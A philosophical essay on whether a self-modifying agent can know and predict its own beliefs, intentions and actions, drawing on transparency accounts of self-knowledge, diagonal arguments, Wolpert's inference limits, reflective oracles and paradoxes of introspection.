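Thinking about Peru reveals what the agent is prepared to assert about Peru, but some attitudes don't show up this way. Gertler's example is Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows that this is superstition, and if someone asks whether he believes it, he considers the evidence and says no. Yet whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and throws a pinch over his shoulder. If he vividly imagines salt falling to the floor and notices his foreboding, he may conclude that he still believes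 it. Some philosophers would deny that Nick's superstition is a belief, but it affects what he does. An edit might similarly leave an agent sincerely reporting that a bridge is safe but refusing to cross it.

For Gilbert Ryle, Nick's second method was the normal one. A review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his claim that John Doe finds out about himself in the same way, in principle, as he finds out about Richard Roe. The review calls Peter Carruthers Ryle's heir. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) proposes that a single "mindreading" faculty gives us all our knowledge of propositional attitudes, our own and other people's. In *Mindreading the self*, he says that this faculty relies on the same sensory channels and many of the same cues when we turn it on ourselves. We may have more to go on in our own case, because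 we can also hear our inner speech, but we still have to interpret it.

If Carruthers is right, the agent will know least about itself just after an edit. If pictures of sails used to come to mind whenever it wanted to go to sea, they may still come after the edit has removed the desire. Roden's worry about old correlations applies here too, because a change in design may break the correlations between cues and attitudes. The agent would have to watch itself for a while, as it might watch a stranger. An edit that damaged its mindreading faculty could make it worse at understanding other people as well as itself. The agent would still learn about its attitudes from evidence and would not have to derive them from physics.

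On the transparency view, the agent can know many of its beliefs almost at once, however strange its new design, if it can still think about the world and still has the concept of belief. Byrne thinks the method extends to desire, so the agent could find out whether it still wants to sail round the world by considering whether the voyage would be desirable. I suspect the agent would do better to use both methods, since they fail in different ways. It would also need to avoid examining itself too much. Gertler cites work by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who found that people often change their attitude to something when asked to explain it.

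### What experience may hide

Roden has another reason to doubt that the agent would understand itself. He calls a feature of experience "dark" if we can't learn much about its structure or nature just by having the experience. His example is the flow of time, which seems continuous. To check that it is, we would have to examine the flow at ever finer grains, which is beyond our attention and memory.

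Roden connects this with Thomas Metzinger's theory that the brain models the world and, as part of it, the self. We don't experience either model as a model, and we seem to be directly aware of the world and our own minds. Metzinger also calls this transparency, but he means that we fail to notice the model, whereas Evans means that we can answer a question about a belief by thinking about what the belief is about. Roden also borrows R. Scott Bakker's idea that the brain is blind to its own vast complexity. If these ideas are right, the agent's impression of its own mind could be mistaken after an edit, and nothing in the impression would reveal the mistake.

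This is a good reason for the agent not to rely on how its mind seems to it, but it doesn't show that the agent can't know what it believes. People can tell the time from a watch without knowing how it works, and the agent can know that it believes Lima is the capital without knowing what beliefs are made of. The transparent method doesn't require it to inspect an inner picture of itself. Darkness makes it harder for the agent to know its moods, fears and desires, which it may have to recognise by how they feel.

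### Belief as a commitment

So far the agent has used the concept of belief to keep track of itself. Moran thinks commitment is more distinctive of our relation to our own beliefs. In a passage that Gertler quotes, he describes awareness of one's belief as awareness of a commitment to its truth. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, explains this commitment by the questions it opens the believer to. If I believe that the butler did it, you can ask me why, and I should answer with reasons that bear on his guilt. I don't have to give such reasons if I'm only supposing that he did it for the sake of argument.

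The commitment helps to explain G. E. Moore's paradox. It would be absurd for me to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. Nick comes close to this when he says that spilling salt doesn't bring bad luck but that he believes it does. Gertler thinks he can justifiably say this, because he is contrasting his present judgment with an old attitude he hasn't managed to shake off.

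The absurdity disappears in the future tense. A person can sensibly say "it is raining, but by next year I won't believe that it rained today", since they may well have forgotten by then. Likewise, the agent can be fully committed to the claim that Lima is the capital of Peru while admitting that it may think otherwise after Tuesday's edit, because that commitment doesn't include a promise about what it will believe later.

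### Can an agent install a belief?

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that nobody could adopt a belief at will. He thought that our inability to blush at will might just be an accident of physiology, but that we can't believe at will because belief by its nature aims at truth. If I could believe at will, I could give myself a belief whether or not it was true. But I could hardly take it to be true while fully aware of how I had acquired it, and if I didn't take it to be true, it wouldn't be a belief.

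The argument has gaps. It requires that anyone with this power could know, on a particular occasion, that they had used it. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, compares the power to forgetting. I know that I can forget things, but I can't know of a particular fact that I have forgotten it and still don't remember it. The handout adds that the comparison may not be fair, because forgetting isn't an action. Jonathan Bennett invented a people called the Credamites, who can will themselves to believe something if they have at least some evidence for it, and who then forget that they did so. A Credamite who is told that he willed a belief either rejects the evidence for this or loses the belief.

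Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, accepts that there could be Credamites but denies that they believe at will. They make themselves believe, which the rest of us can also do, though more clumsily. For example, if I want to believe that the lights are on in my office, I can switch them on. The belief is then a product of my action, not itself an action. To believe at will, I would have to settle whether something is true using reasons that I think show only that believing it would be good. Hieronymi thinks this makes no more sense than subtracting two by adding one.

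Hieronymi's argument allows an agent to make itself believe something, and editing is a very direct way of doing so. The question is whether the edit produces a belief. Suppose the agent installs the belief that its voyage will go well, because confident sailors sleep better. If someone asks why it thinks the voyage will go well and it can only answer "because I installed that belief on Tuesday", it has said nothing about the voyage. It may then find better reasons, stop believing, or end up like Nick, with an attitude that affects its behaviour but that it wouldn't defend. It could delete its memory of the edit, as the Credamites do, but then it would also have to falsify its log, which it needs to detect accidental changes.

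The difficulty is much smaller if the agent installs only what it has reason to think true. For example, it might copy a good atlas into its memory. If asked why it believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, it could cite the atlas, as people do after reading one. So an agent that can install beliefs by editing itself can have beliefs in Moran's sense. If it edited itself until it no longer cared whether any of its states were true, then on this account it would have no beliefs for the concept to describe.

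### Intentions and plans

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), describes a role for intentions that prediction alone doesn't fill. Once I intend to sail round the world, I treat the matter as settled and can plan on that basis. I buy charts, turn down a job that starts in the spring, and stop asking myself whether to go. If I reopened the question whenever my mood changed, I couldn't organise anything that takes long to prepare.

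The agent's Agenda seems to need intentions of this kind. In Bratman's example, which Byrne repeats, a man intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down his sneakers, but doesn't intend to wear them down. Similarly, the agent might edit itself to halve the delay between two modules, expecting that this will also make them run hotter. If they run hotter but no faster, the edit has failed, and the agent needs to know which effect it intended. Roelofs lists telling intentional from unintentional actions among the functions that people have thought require self-knowledge, but argues that knowing what "we" are doing could sometimes serve instead.

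Roden could reply that a list of structural targets would be enough. But if the agent keeps to an entry on the list, arranges other edits around it, and drops it only when there is reason to, then the entry does most of what Bratman thinks an intention does. The agent would still have a use for the concept of intention, even if all its intentions were about modules and delays.

### A policy instead of a forecast

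Roden treats "I will keep this belief unless I find evidence against it" as a prediction that a hyperplastic agent can't make, but such a sentence can also express an intention. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that Byrne discusses, a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be estimating her chances or announcing that she means to fail. The agent might likewise mean its sentence about belief as a policy that it intends to enforce.

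The agent can't simply intend to go on believing something, if Hieronymi is right that no one can intend to believe. She argues that we can't intend at will either, since a reason for having an intention is not always a reason for doing the thing intended. But the agent can intend to follow a policy for how it treats its beliefs, and it has good reasons to do so.

1. Before an edit, the agent records the belief and the evidence for it.
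2. It makes no edit for the purpose of removing the belief, unless it has found evidence against it.
3. After the edit, it asks itself the question again before looking at the record.
4. If its answer has changed, it rereads the evidence and reconsiders.

In the fourth step, if the evidence is good and the agent can still follow it, the agent will come to believe in the ordinary way that Lima is the capital, much as a mathematician who has forgotten why a theorem is true can convince herself again by reading her old notes. The agent doesn't have to install the belief or understand its own internal workings.

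With the policy, the agent still has to do some forecasting. Someone who resolves to give up smoking isn't making a prediction, but the resolution would have little point if she expected to forget it soon. Similarly, the agent must have some confidence that it will keep the policy, since an edit could remove the policy too. Forecasting this is still easier than forecasting thousands of separate beliefs, and the agent can ask somebody else to remind it.

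The problem is harder if an edit changes how the agent judges evidence. Suppose it rereads its notes on Peru and finds them unconvincing. The edit may have improved its judgment or damaged it, and the agent has to use that same judgment to decide which. The condition "unless I find evidence against it" now covers different circumstances than it did when the agent adopted the policy. Education can also change people's standards of evidence, but they can usually give some reason for the change. The agent could test its new judgment on questions it can check independently, such as tomorrow's weather, but this would help less with questions of value.

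### Would the agent be arational?

Roden would reply with his claim that such agents are "arational", since good reasons can't guarantee that a belief survives an edit. He concludes that they could not see themselves as being in what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where people justify what they think and do, and that they would need to model themselves with something other than folk psychology.

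The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A barrister in the early stages of dementia can't rule out losing any of her beliefs, however well founded. In court, she can still weigh the evidence, answer objections and change her mind when she hears a good one. She can hold a belief for good reasons even if an accident could still take it from her. The agent can be responsive to reasons between edits in the same way.

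Roden's argument is stronger if the edits come so fast that the agent can't finish a train of thought, or if they keep changing its standards of evidence. Such an agent might reach conclusions, but it could hardly regard them as its considered views. Roden's definition of a hyperplastic agent allows such edits but doesn't require them, and an agent with any use for careful reasoning, including reasoning about its next edit, would have a motive to avoid them.

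Roden also argues that an arational agent could survive. It would need reliable methods for choosing edits that don't kill it, but such methods, like a map, can be reliable without being answerable to reasons. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, he makes a related suggestion. He thinks musical improvisation involves a kind of autonomy that isn't governed by rules, and that this might be a model for how very different agents could act. These are fair arguments that an agent could do well without giving itself reasons. They don't show that a hyperplastic agent would have to live like that, and Roden's own view of its situation suggests otherwise. He says the agent would need to update its self-model before every intervention. When the model and a fresh measurement disagree, the agent has to decide which to trust. It could follow an automatic rule, but that rule may have suited only an earlier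 design, and Roden thinks such an agent can't count on old generalisations to carry over. It would then have to ask what grounds it has for trusting each.

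## Can any agent fully predict itself?

An agent that never modifies itself can still fail to predict its own actions. Roden attributes his agent's poor foresight to the gap between physical and psychological descriptions. But if some of the difficulty in self-prediction affects every agent, whatever terms it uses to describe itself, that part gives a self-modifying agent no special reason to drop the concepts of belief and desire.

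### Doing the opposite

Suppose Ana builds a box with a red lamp, a green lamp and a keypad. At 11:59 somebody types in a prediction of which lamp will light at noon, and at noon the box lights the other one. The box could be built with a few relays and a clock. Every prediction typed into it is false, even if the forecaster knows exactly how it works. Ismael calls such a box a counterpredictive device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. She asks what would happen if the intellect Laplace imagined, which knows every force and the position of every particle and can therefore work out the whole future, had to reveal its prediction to such a device.

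The forecaster can still predict the box correctly by typing "red" and writing "green" on a piece of paper. So the box is perfectly predictable as long as the true prediction doesn't reach it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue that determinism makes prediction possible in principle for an observer outside the universe, but doesn't guarantee it for one inside. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that cases like the box have any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right for Ana's box, since the forecaster is also inside the universe and can still predict it correctly on paper.

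Self-prediction is harder because the forecaster and the thing forecast are the same. If Ana puts the forecaster in the box and wires its prediction to the lamps, the box will always be wrong about itself. If she instead seals the forecaster off from the lamps, it might be right, but the box can no longer use the forecast to decide what to do. An agent usually wants to forecast its own behaviour so that it can plan, and to plan with the forecast it must let the forecast affect what it does.

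Most agents aren't contrary. Ana expects to leave work by five, and expecting it doesn't make her stay. So the argument shows only that some dispositions prevent an agent from predicting itself.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing applied the same trick to computer programs. If a program, Checker, could always work out whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input, we could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. If Checker predicts that it would, Contrary runs for ever, and otherwise Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table showing whether each program down the side stops on each text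 along the top, Contrary reverses the entries on the diagonal.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies this to choices. A general method for predicting what agents will choose could be turned into a Checker, so there is no such method.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result about stopping to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that, for any such property, no program can always determine which programs have it. For example, an agent might want to test whether possible new designs would answer "yes" when asked if Lima is the capital of Peru. For any program whose stopping is in doubt, there is a design that responds to the question by first running that program and then answering "yes". This design answers "yes" only if the program stops, so a test that was always right about the answer could also be used to determine whether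 any program stops, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem leaves a good deal open. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but anybody can see that a program consisting of the instruction to print "yes" will print "yes". Engineers prove much harder things about programs that they have written with a proof in mind. An agent choosing its next design could consider only designs that it can prove will give the right answer about Lima. It would have to reject many good designs because it couldn't find a proof, but it doesn't need a verdict on every program that anyone could write. (Whether it can trust a successor's proofs is a further problem, which comes from Löb's theorem.)

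The theorem also doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length, which the agent can check directly. And it assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer could in principle find out which by waiting. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so for real machines the important question is how long a prediction takes.

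### No general shortcut

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) addresses this question with a version of the diagonal argument that includes a time limit. He calls anything that answers yes-or-no problems a decider, and his proof begins by numbering the deciders and the problems.

1. Give each decider a time limit, which depends on the length of its description and of the problem. If it hasn't answered by then, count its answer as no. Anyone can now find out a decider's answer by running it until the limit.
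2. Suppose there were a general method for working out any decider's answer within the same limit.
3. Build a decider that takes a number *k*, uses the method to work out how decider *k* answers problem *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
4. This decider has a number too. On the problem with that number, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider does. A method can work out the contrary decider's answers, but it takes something like the square of the time limit. Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and he thinks this is why people feel their decisions are free even if physics determines them.

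Lloyd sometimes states the result more strongly than the proof allows. He writes, for example, that predicting our decisions takes at least as much computation, on average, as making them. The proof shows only that a fully general method must be slow for some decisions. A decider that counts to a billion and then always answers no is easy to predict instantly. Lloyd gives another example from a Santa Fe restaurant where he and his wife used to have lunch. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, without having to simulate his brain.

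"Time" here means the number of computational steps, so a copy of an agent on faster hardware could reach a decision before the original did. An agent could test an edit this way, by trying it on a copy of itself, and Lloyd's result suggests that for some designs there will be no quicker test.

### Popper and MacKay on knowing one's own future

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. One of his arguments compares the machine to Laurence Sterne's Tristram Shandy, whose autobiography falls further behind his life the longer he writes. To predict itself, the machine needs a complete and current description of itself, but recording the description changes the machine and so makes the description out of date. Popper also drew on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system for arithmetic leaves some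 arithmetical questions undecided, and Takács treats this as the origin of the modern paradox of predictability. A review of Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books calls his point about calculators reasonable.

The Tristram Shandy argument works better for a machine's complete momentary state than for its design. Programmers have long known how to write programs that can access their own full source code without any regress. Few predictions need a complete description of anything, and Ana can predict that she will leave at five without a list of her neurons.

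The brain researcher Donald MacKay had a subtler argument. Suppose an observer has studied Ana's brain and predicts that she will order soup. If she came to believe this, her brain would no longer be in the state the observer studied. The observer could allow for that and work out a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But that prediction is based on how her brain would be if she believed it. If she rejected it, she might order something else and be right to have rejected it. MacKay's test, as the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2011) describes it, is whether there is a prediction that Ana would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve. If there isn't, she isn't obliged to accept any prediction of her choice before she makes it, although other people may be right to accept one.

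If Ana can't stand anything on the menu except the soup, she will order it whether or not she believes the prediction, so she would be wrong to disbelieve it. MacKay's argument is convincing for a prediction of her exact brain state, since believing it would presumably change that state. It is weaker for the prediction that she will order soup, because many different brain states lead to the same order. Most everyday predictions based on what people want are of this rough kind.

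### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a limit that doesn't depend on computers. He treats a device as two facts about the history of the universe, namely how somebody set it up and whether its final answer is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

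No device can infer everything, because none can infer its own answer to the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. A faster computer or different laws of physics wouldn't help, and neither would telling the device beforehand what its answer will be.

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) illustrates a second theorem with two people, Bob and Alice. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice is about to think "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is about to think anything other than "yes". For both to be right, their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible. More generally, Bob and Alice can't both reliably predict each other's answers if neither person's situation restricts the questions the other can be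 asked.

Wolpert calls some of his proofs "almost trivial", and his theorems apply widely because they rely on very special questions that the devices can't answer correctly. He also proves that for any particular quantity, there could be a device that infers it. He says Laplace was wrong only in a limited sense. An agent might still predict every meal it will order, even if it can't predict its answer to a question about that same answer.

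### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In a footnote, Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of becoming known. Engineers routinely design control systems that do this. In 1954, Herbert Simon worked out when a published forecast based on election polls can still be correct, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for economic forecasts.

Suppose that the more confidently people forecast that Ana will go to a party, the less she wants to go. If they announce a probability *p*, the chance that she goes is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. With no effect from the forecast, the chance would be 0.8. But if they announce 0.8, it falls to 0.4, and if they announce 0.4, it rises to 0.6. The forecast is correct only if it equals the chance that results from announcing it:

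*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53.

If the forecasters announce a 0.53 chance that Ana will go, her chance of going is 0.53. They don't have to keep the forecast secret, and Ana can make the same forecast about herself.

A correct forecast always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the chance. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, a correct forecast is a point where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The chance can't be less than 0 or more than 1, so the curve starts on or above the line at a forecast of 0 and ends on or below it at a forecast of 1. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the line somewhere.

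No forecast of the contrary box can be correct, because the box's response jumps. If it lights the red lamp whenever the forecast chance of red is below 0.5, and the green lamp otherwise, the actual chance of red drops from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the forecast. If Ana adds some randomness, so that the chance of red falls steeply but smoothly as the forecast rises past 0.5, there is a correct forecast again. But that forecast is close to 0.5, so it gives very little idea of which lamp will light.

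When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose confidence encourages Ana, so that if she forecasts a probability *p* of finishing a marathon, her actual chance is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all be correct, and she can't use the formula to choose between them. If she is free to choose what to expect, choosing the forecast comes close to choosing whether to finish.

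### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a similar idea to let programs predict one another and themselves. It begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have read each other's code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can foresee this and play tails, but the first can foresee that too and should have played tails. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

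Their solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that any program may consult, including programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. A query consists of a program that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, and a number *p* between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if it answers as follows.

- If the probability that the program outputs 1 is greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
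- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle about itself, with *p* set to 0.5, and then output the opposite of the answer. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.5, the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, where the oracle may answer at random. If it answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle's answers are correct.

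It is harder to show that one oracle could handle every program at once, because programs can query it about each other. The proof uses a fixed point, as in the party example.

1. Take any table listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query.
2. Work out how every program would behave if it used an oracle with those probabilities.
3. Find all the tables that would be correct about that behaviour.

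If the original table is among them, it describes a reflective oracle. Without random answers there might be no such table, because the correct answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passed *p*, just as the contrary box jumps from one lamp to the other. Allowing any mixture of answers at exactly *p* removes the jump, so Fallenstein and colleagues can apply a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that at least one table is correct about the behaviour it produces. In matching pennies, two programs that use such an oracle to maximise their expected winnings each play heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither program could do better by changing its strategy alone.

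Reflective oracles therefore show that accurate probabilistic self-prediction involves no contradiction, but they don't make it practical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can produce better and better approximations to such an oracle, but can't determine at any stage how good its approximation is. The paper also uses the oracle to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

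It can be useful for an agent to predict its own actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth 2025) compares such an agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI plans its own actions but doesn't predict them. Suppose a robot like AIXI is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room scrambles its decisions. The robot would keep going back into the room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicted its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there.

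Self-prediction can also make an agent too cautious. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure whether it would swim or sink, it may never jump in. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but has since added a note that the proof doesn't work.

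### Predicting a choice while making it

Wyeth remarks that for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction". The phrase comes from a dispute among philosophers about whether people can assign probabilities to their own options while deciding what to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think they can't. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines two of their arguments and is not convinced.

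The first argument assumes that a person's probability for an event can be measured by the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to visit her brother tonight, and a colleague offers her ten pounds if she goes. She can win the bet by going, so whether she should accept depends on whether a visit plus ten pounds is better than an evening at home, not on how likely she thought the visit was. Her betting odds therefore don't reveal a probability, and if probabilities are nothing more than betting odds, she has no probability for visiting. The second argument is that such a probability would be useless to her, since she will choose by comparing how good her options are.

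The betting argument seems to prove less than Spohn and Levi want. A warm thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but this doesn't mean the drop had no temperature before. Similarly, offering Ana a bet may change how likely she is to go, but this doesn't show that she had no opinion about how likely she was to go before the offer. Such an opinion might also be useful to her. Before she has made up her mind, she might want to tell her brother how likely she is to come, or decide whether to book a taxi. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek tries to rebut many of the arguments on Levi's side and suggests several uses for the probabilities that deliberators give to their own choices. James Joyce also thinks deliberators can have these probabilities, but he holds that people who regard themselves as free to choose needn't match them to the evidence they had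 beforehand.

Levi was not persuaded, and in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* he defends the thesis that nobody can coherently deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek refutes some bad arguments for this view but overlooks its best version, and with it a real puzzle about how agents should treat evidence of what they are likely to do. Suppose a man is deciding whether to apologise to his sister, and he has decided to do so ten times before and lost his nerve each time. He would be foolish to ignore this, but if he treats it as settling the matter, he is no longer deciding.

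Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a different claim, that a free agent's choice might sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it, although the agent doesn't choose at random. The contrary box is such a case if the forecaster has to tell it the prediction. Levi's thesis doesn't depend on contrariness, and would apply even to an agent that tried to do what was predicted.

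The dispute does little for Roden's argument. It concerns options that someone is choosing between now, and nobody in it denies that Ana can predict what she will believe about Peru next week. If Levi is right, an agent can't assign a probability to making an edit while it is deciding whether to make it, but it can still ask what it would believe if it did. (An agent's beliefs about its own present beliefs raise paradoxes of their own.)

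### Do the limits favour physical descriptions?

Roden's agent can't escape these limits on self-prediction by describing itself in physical or computational terms. The contrary box would work just as well if people typed in a forecast of the voltage across one of its relays. Contrary does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so it would defeat Checker whatever vocabulary Checker used.

The agent can use its wiring plan to see how many modules a new design has and how they are connected. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, just as it does not rule out measuring the length of a program. But no method can determine for every design whether one module will ever stop responding to another, because that depends on what the design will do. Predicting whether the design will still give the right answer about Lima is difficult for the same reason. If Roden's Agenda can contain only what the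 agent can check in advance, it will lose many engineering targets as well as the psychological ones.

The limits even give the agent some reason to keep rough psychological descriptions. There is no general shortcut to predicting what a system will do, so shortcuts that work for particular systems are valuable. Lloyd's wife had a very good one for predicting what he would order. If asked how she knew, she would probably have said that he likes chile rellenos. Her method worked because his tastes had lasted for years. Roden doubts whether a hyperplastic agent's tastes would last, and the halting problem has no bearing on that doubt.

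## Can an agent hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs?

After each edit, a self-modifying agent has to find out what it now believes. It can usually do this by thinking about the world, but some beliefs about its own beliefs become false when it forms them. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, imagines an agent with only two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two, it then has three, and the new one is false. The agent can correct this by believing instead that it has exactly three, but some other sentences can't be corrected in this way.

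### The undecided visitor

In Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, a visitor comes to an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The rules imply that the native is a knight if and only if the visitor never believes he is one, and a visitor who accepts the rules knows this.

Suppose the visitor comes to believe that the native is a knight. If he is aware of his own beliefs, he also believes that he believes this. But knights tell the truth, so he must also believe that he doesn't believe it, which is a contradiction. Now suppose he comes to believe that the native is a knave. He then takes the native's statement to be false, so he thinks he will believe the native is a knight. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if he really believes whatever he thinks he believes. A stable visitor would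 therefore believe that the native is both a knight and a knave.

So a consistent and stable visitor never decides whether the native is a knight. Anyone watching can see that the native is one, because what he said has turned out to be true. The visitor can't safely reason the same way, because that reasoning assumes the visitor is consistent. If he were sure of that, and knew how he reasoned, he would conclude that the native was a knight and so become inconsistent. Smullyan, who had written about such reasoners in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), points out that the puzzle is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with a reasoner in place of a mathematical system.

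### Why perfect introspection breaks down

The visitor stays consistent by leaving the question open, but only as long as he doesn't notice that he will always leave it open. An agent with perfect introspection would notice, because whenever it believes something, it believes that it does, and whenever it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, proves that no consistent agent can have perfect introspection, accept elementary arithmetic, and believe what follows from its beliefs.

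Arithmetic lets the agent talk about its own sentences by numbering them and making statements about the numbers. Gödel's diagonal method then gives a sentence, S, that the agent can prove equivalent to "the agent does not believe S".

1. Suppose the agent believes S. Then it believes that it believes S.
2. Since it knows what S is equivalent to, it also believes that it does *not* believe S. That is a contradiction, so the agent can't believe S after all.
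3. By introspection, it believes that it does not believe S.
4. But this is equivalent to S, so it believes S, which step 2 ruled out.

The argument doesn't assume that any of the agent's beliefs about the world are true, but two older results do assume something about truth. Richard Montague's 1963 result is about knowledge, and Perlis gives a quick proof of a similar theorem. Let S now be equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know S. But this reasoning proves S, so an agent that can follow it knows S.

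Richmond Thomason's 1980 result is about an agent that may have false beliefs but believes, for each claim, that if it believes the claim, then the claim is true. This agent can work through Montague's argument and conclude that it doesn't believe S. It then comes to believe S and notices that it does, so it believes both that it does and that it doesn't believe S. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent ends up believing everything.

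The table lists what each proof assumes in Bolander's versions. For Montague, read "knows" in place of "believes".

| Assumption | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent believes is true | yes | no | no |
| The agent believes that its beliefs are true | yes | yes | no |
| It accepts logic and elementary arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| It believes what follows from its beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
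| It never believes both a claim and its opposite | no | yes | yes |
| If it believes something, it believes that it does | no | yes | yes |
| If it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't | no | no | yes |

An agent can't avoid these results by giving up the concept of belief, as Roden thinks a hyperplastic agent would. Bolander notes that one could equally read the principles as about truth or provability. An agent that tracked only which sentences were in its archive could still construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not in the archive". If it wanted the archive to include a complete and accurate account of the archive's contents, it would run into the same contradiction.

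### Accidental paradoxes

An agent can run into this kind of problem during an ordinary task, without considering a contrived sentence like S. In an example from Bolander, a user asks a robot to put a striped block on top of a dotted one. The robot has no information about a striped block, so it should ask where the block is, which requires it to realise that it knows nothing about the block. But if the robot knows that it knows nothing about the striped block, then it does know something about the striped block. Given the principle that whatever the robot knows is true, its knowledge base is now inconsistent.

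A self-modifying agent could easily make the same mistake. After an edit that went badly, it might conclude that it no longer has any beliefs about Peru, which would itself be a belief about Peru. It could avoid this contradiction by defining "about" more carefully, but it may not spot every such belief in advance.

A popular way to avoid the contradictions is to treat "the agent believes that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence much as "not" does, instead of as a predicate that applies to the names of sentences. The usual operator languages can't construct S, but they also can't express "some of my beliefs are false", which an agent that edits itself has good reason to believe. Perlis argues that the contradictions return anyway if the language can describe replacing one expression with another, as people do when they ask why you said "John" instead of "Mr Smith".

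Des Rivières and Levesque kept the predicate but applied the principles of introspection only to a restricted class of sentences, and proved that the result was consistent. Bolander finds their class too small because it leaves out every sentence that generalises over the agent's beliefs. He draws a graph with arrows from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. He looks for large classes of sentences that leave out the ones that could make the theory inconsistent.

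Perlis also suggests taking time into account. An agent that introspects is examining the beliefs it had a moment ago, and problems arise when a theory treats the two moments as one. Suppose T is equivalent to "the agent does not believe T on Monday". If the agent leaves T undecided on Monday, it can read Monday's log on Tuesday, find that T isn't there, and believe T without contradicting itself. This approach suits an agent that already keeps a log of its beliefs. However, the log always describes a slightly earlier version of the agent, which matters more the faster the agent changes.

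### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

Degrees of belief allow another solution. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the agent's probability for G is below one half", and suppose the agent is certain of every truth about its own probabilities.

- If its probability for G is below 0.5, it is certain of this, so it is certain of G. Its probability for G is then 1.
- If its probability for G is 0.5 or more, it is certain of that too, so it is certain that G is false. Its probability for G is then 0.

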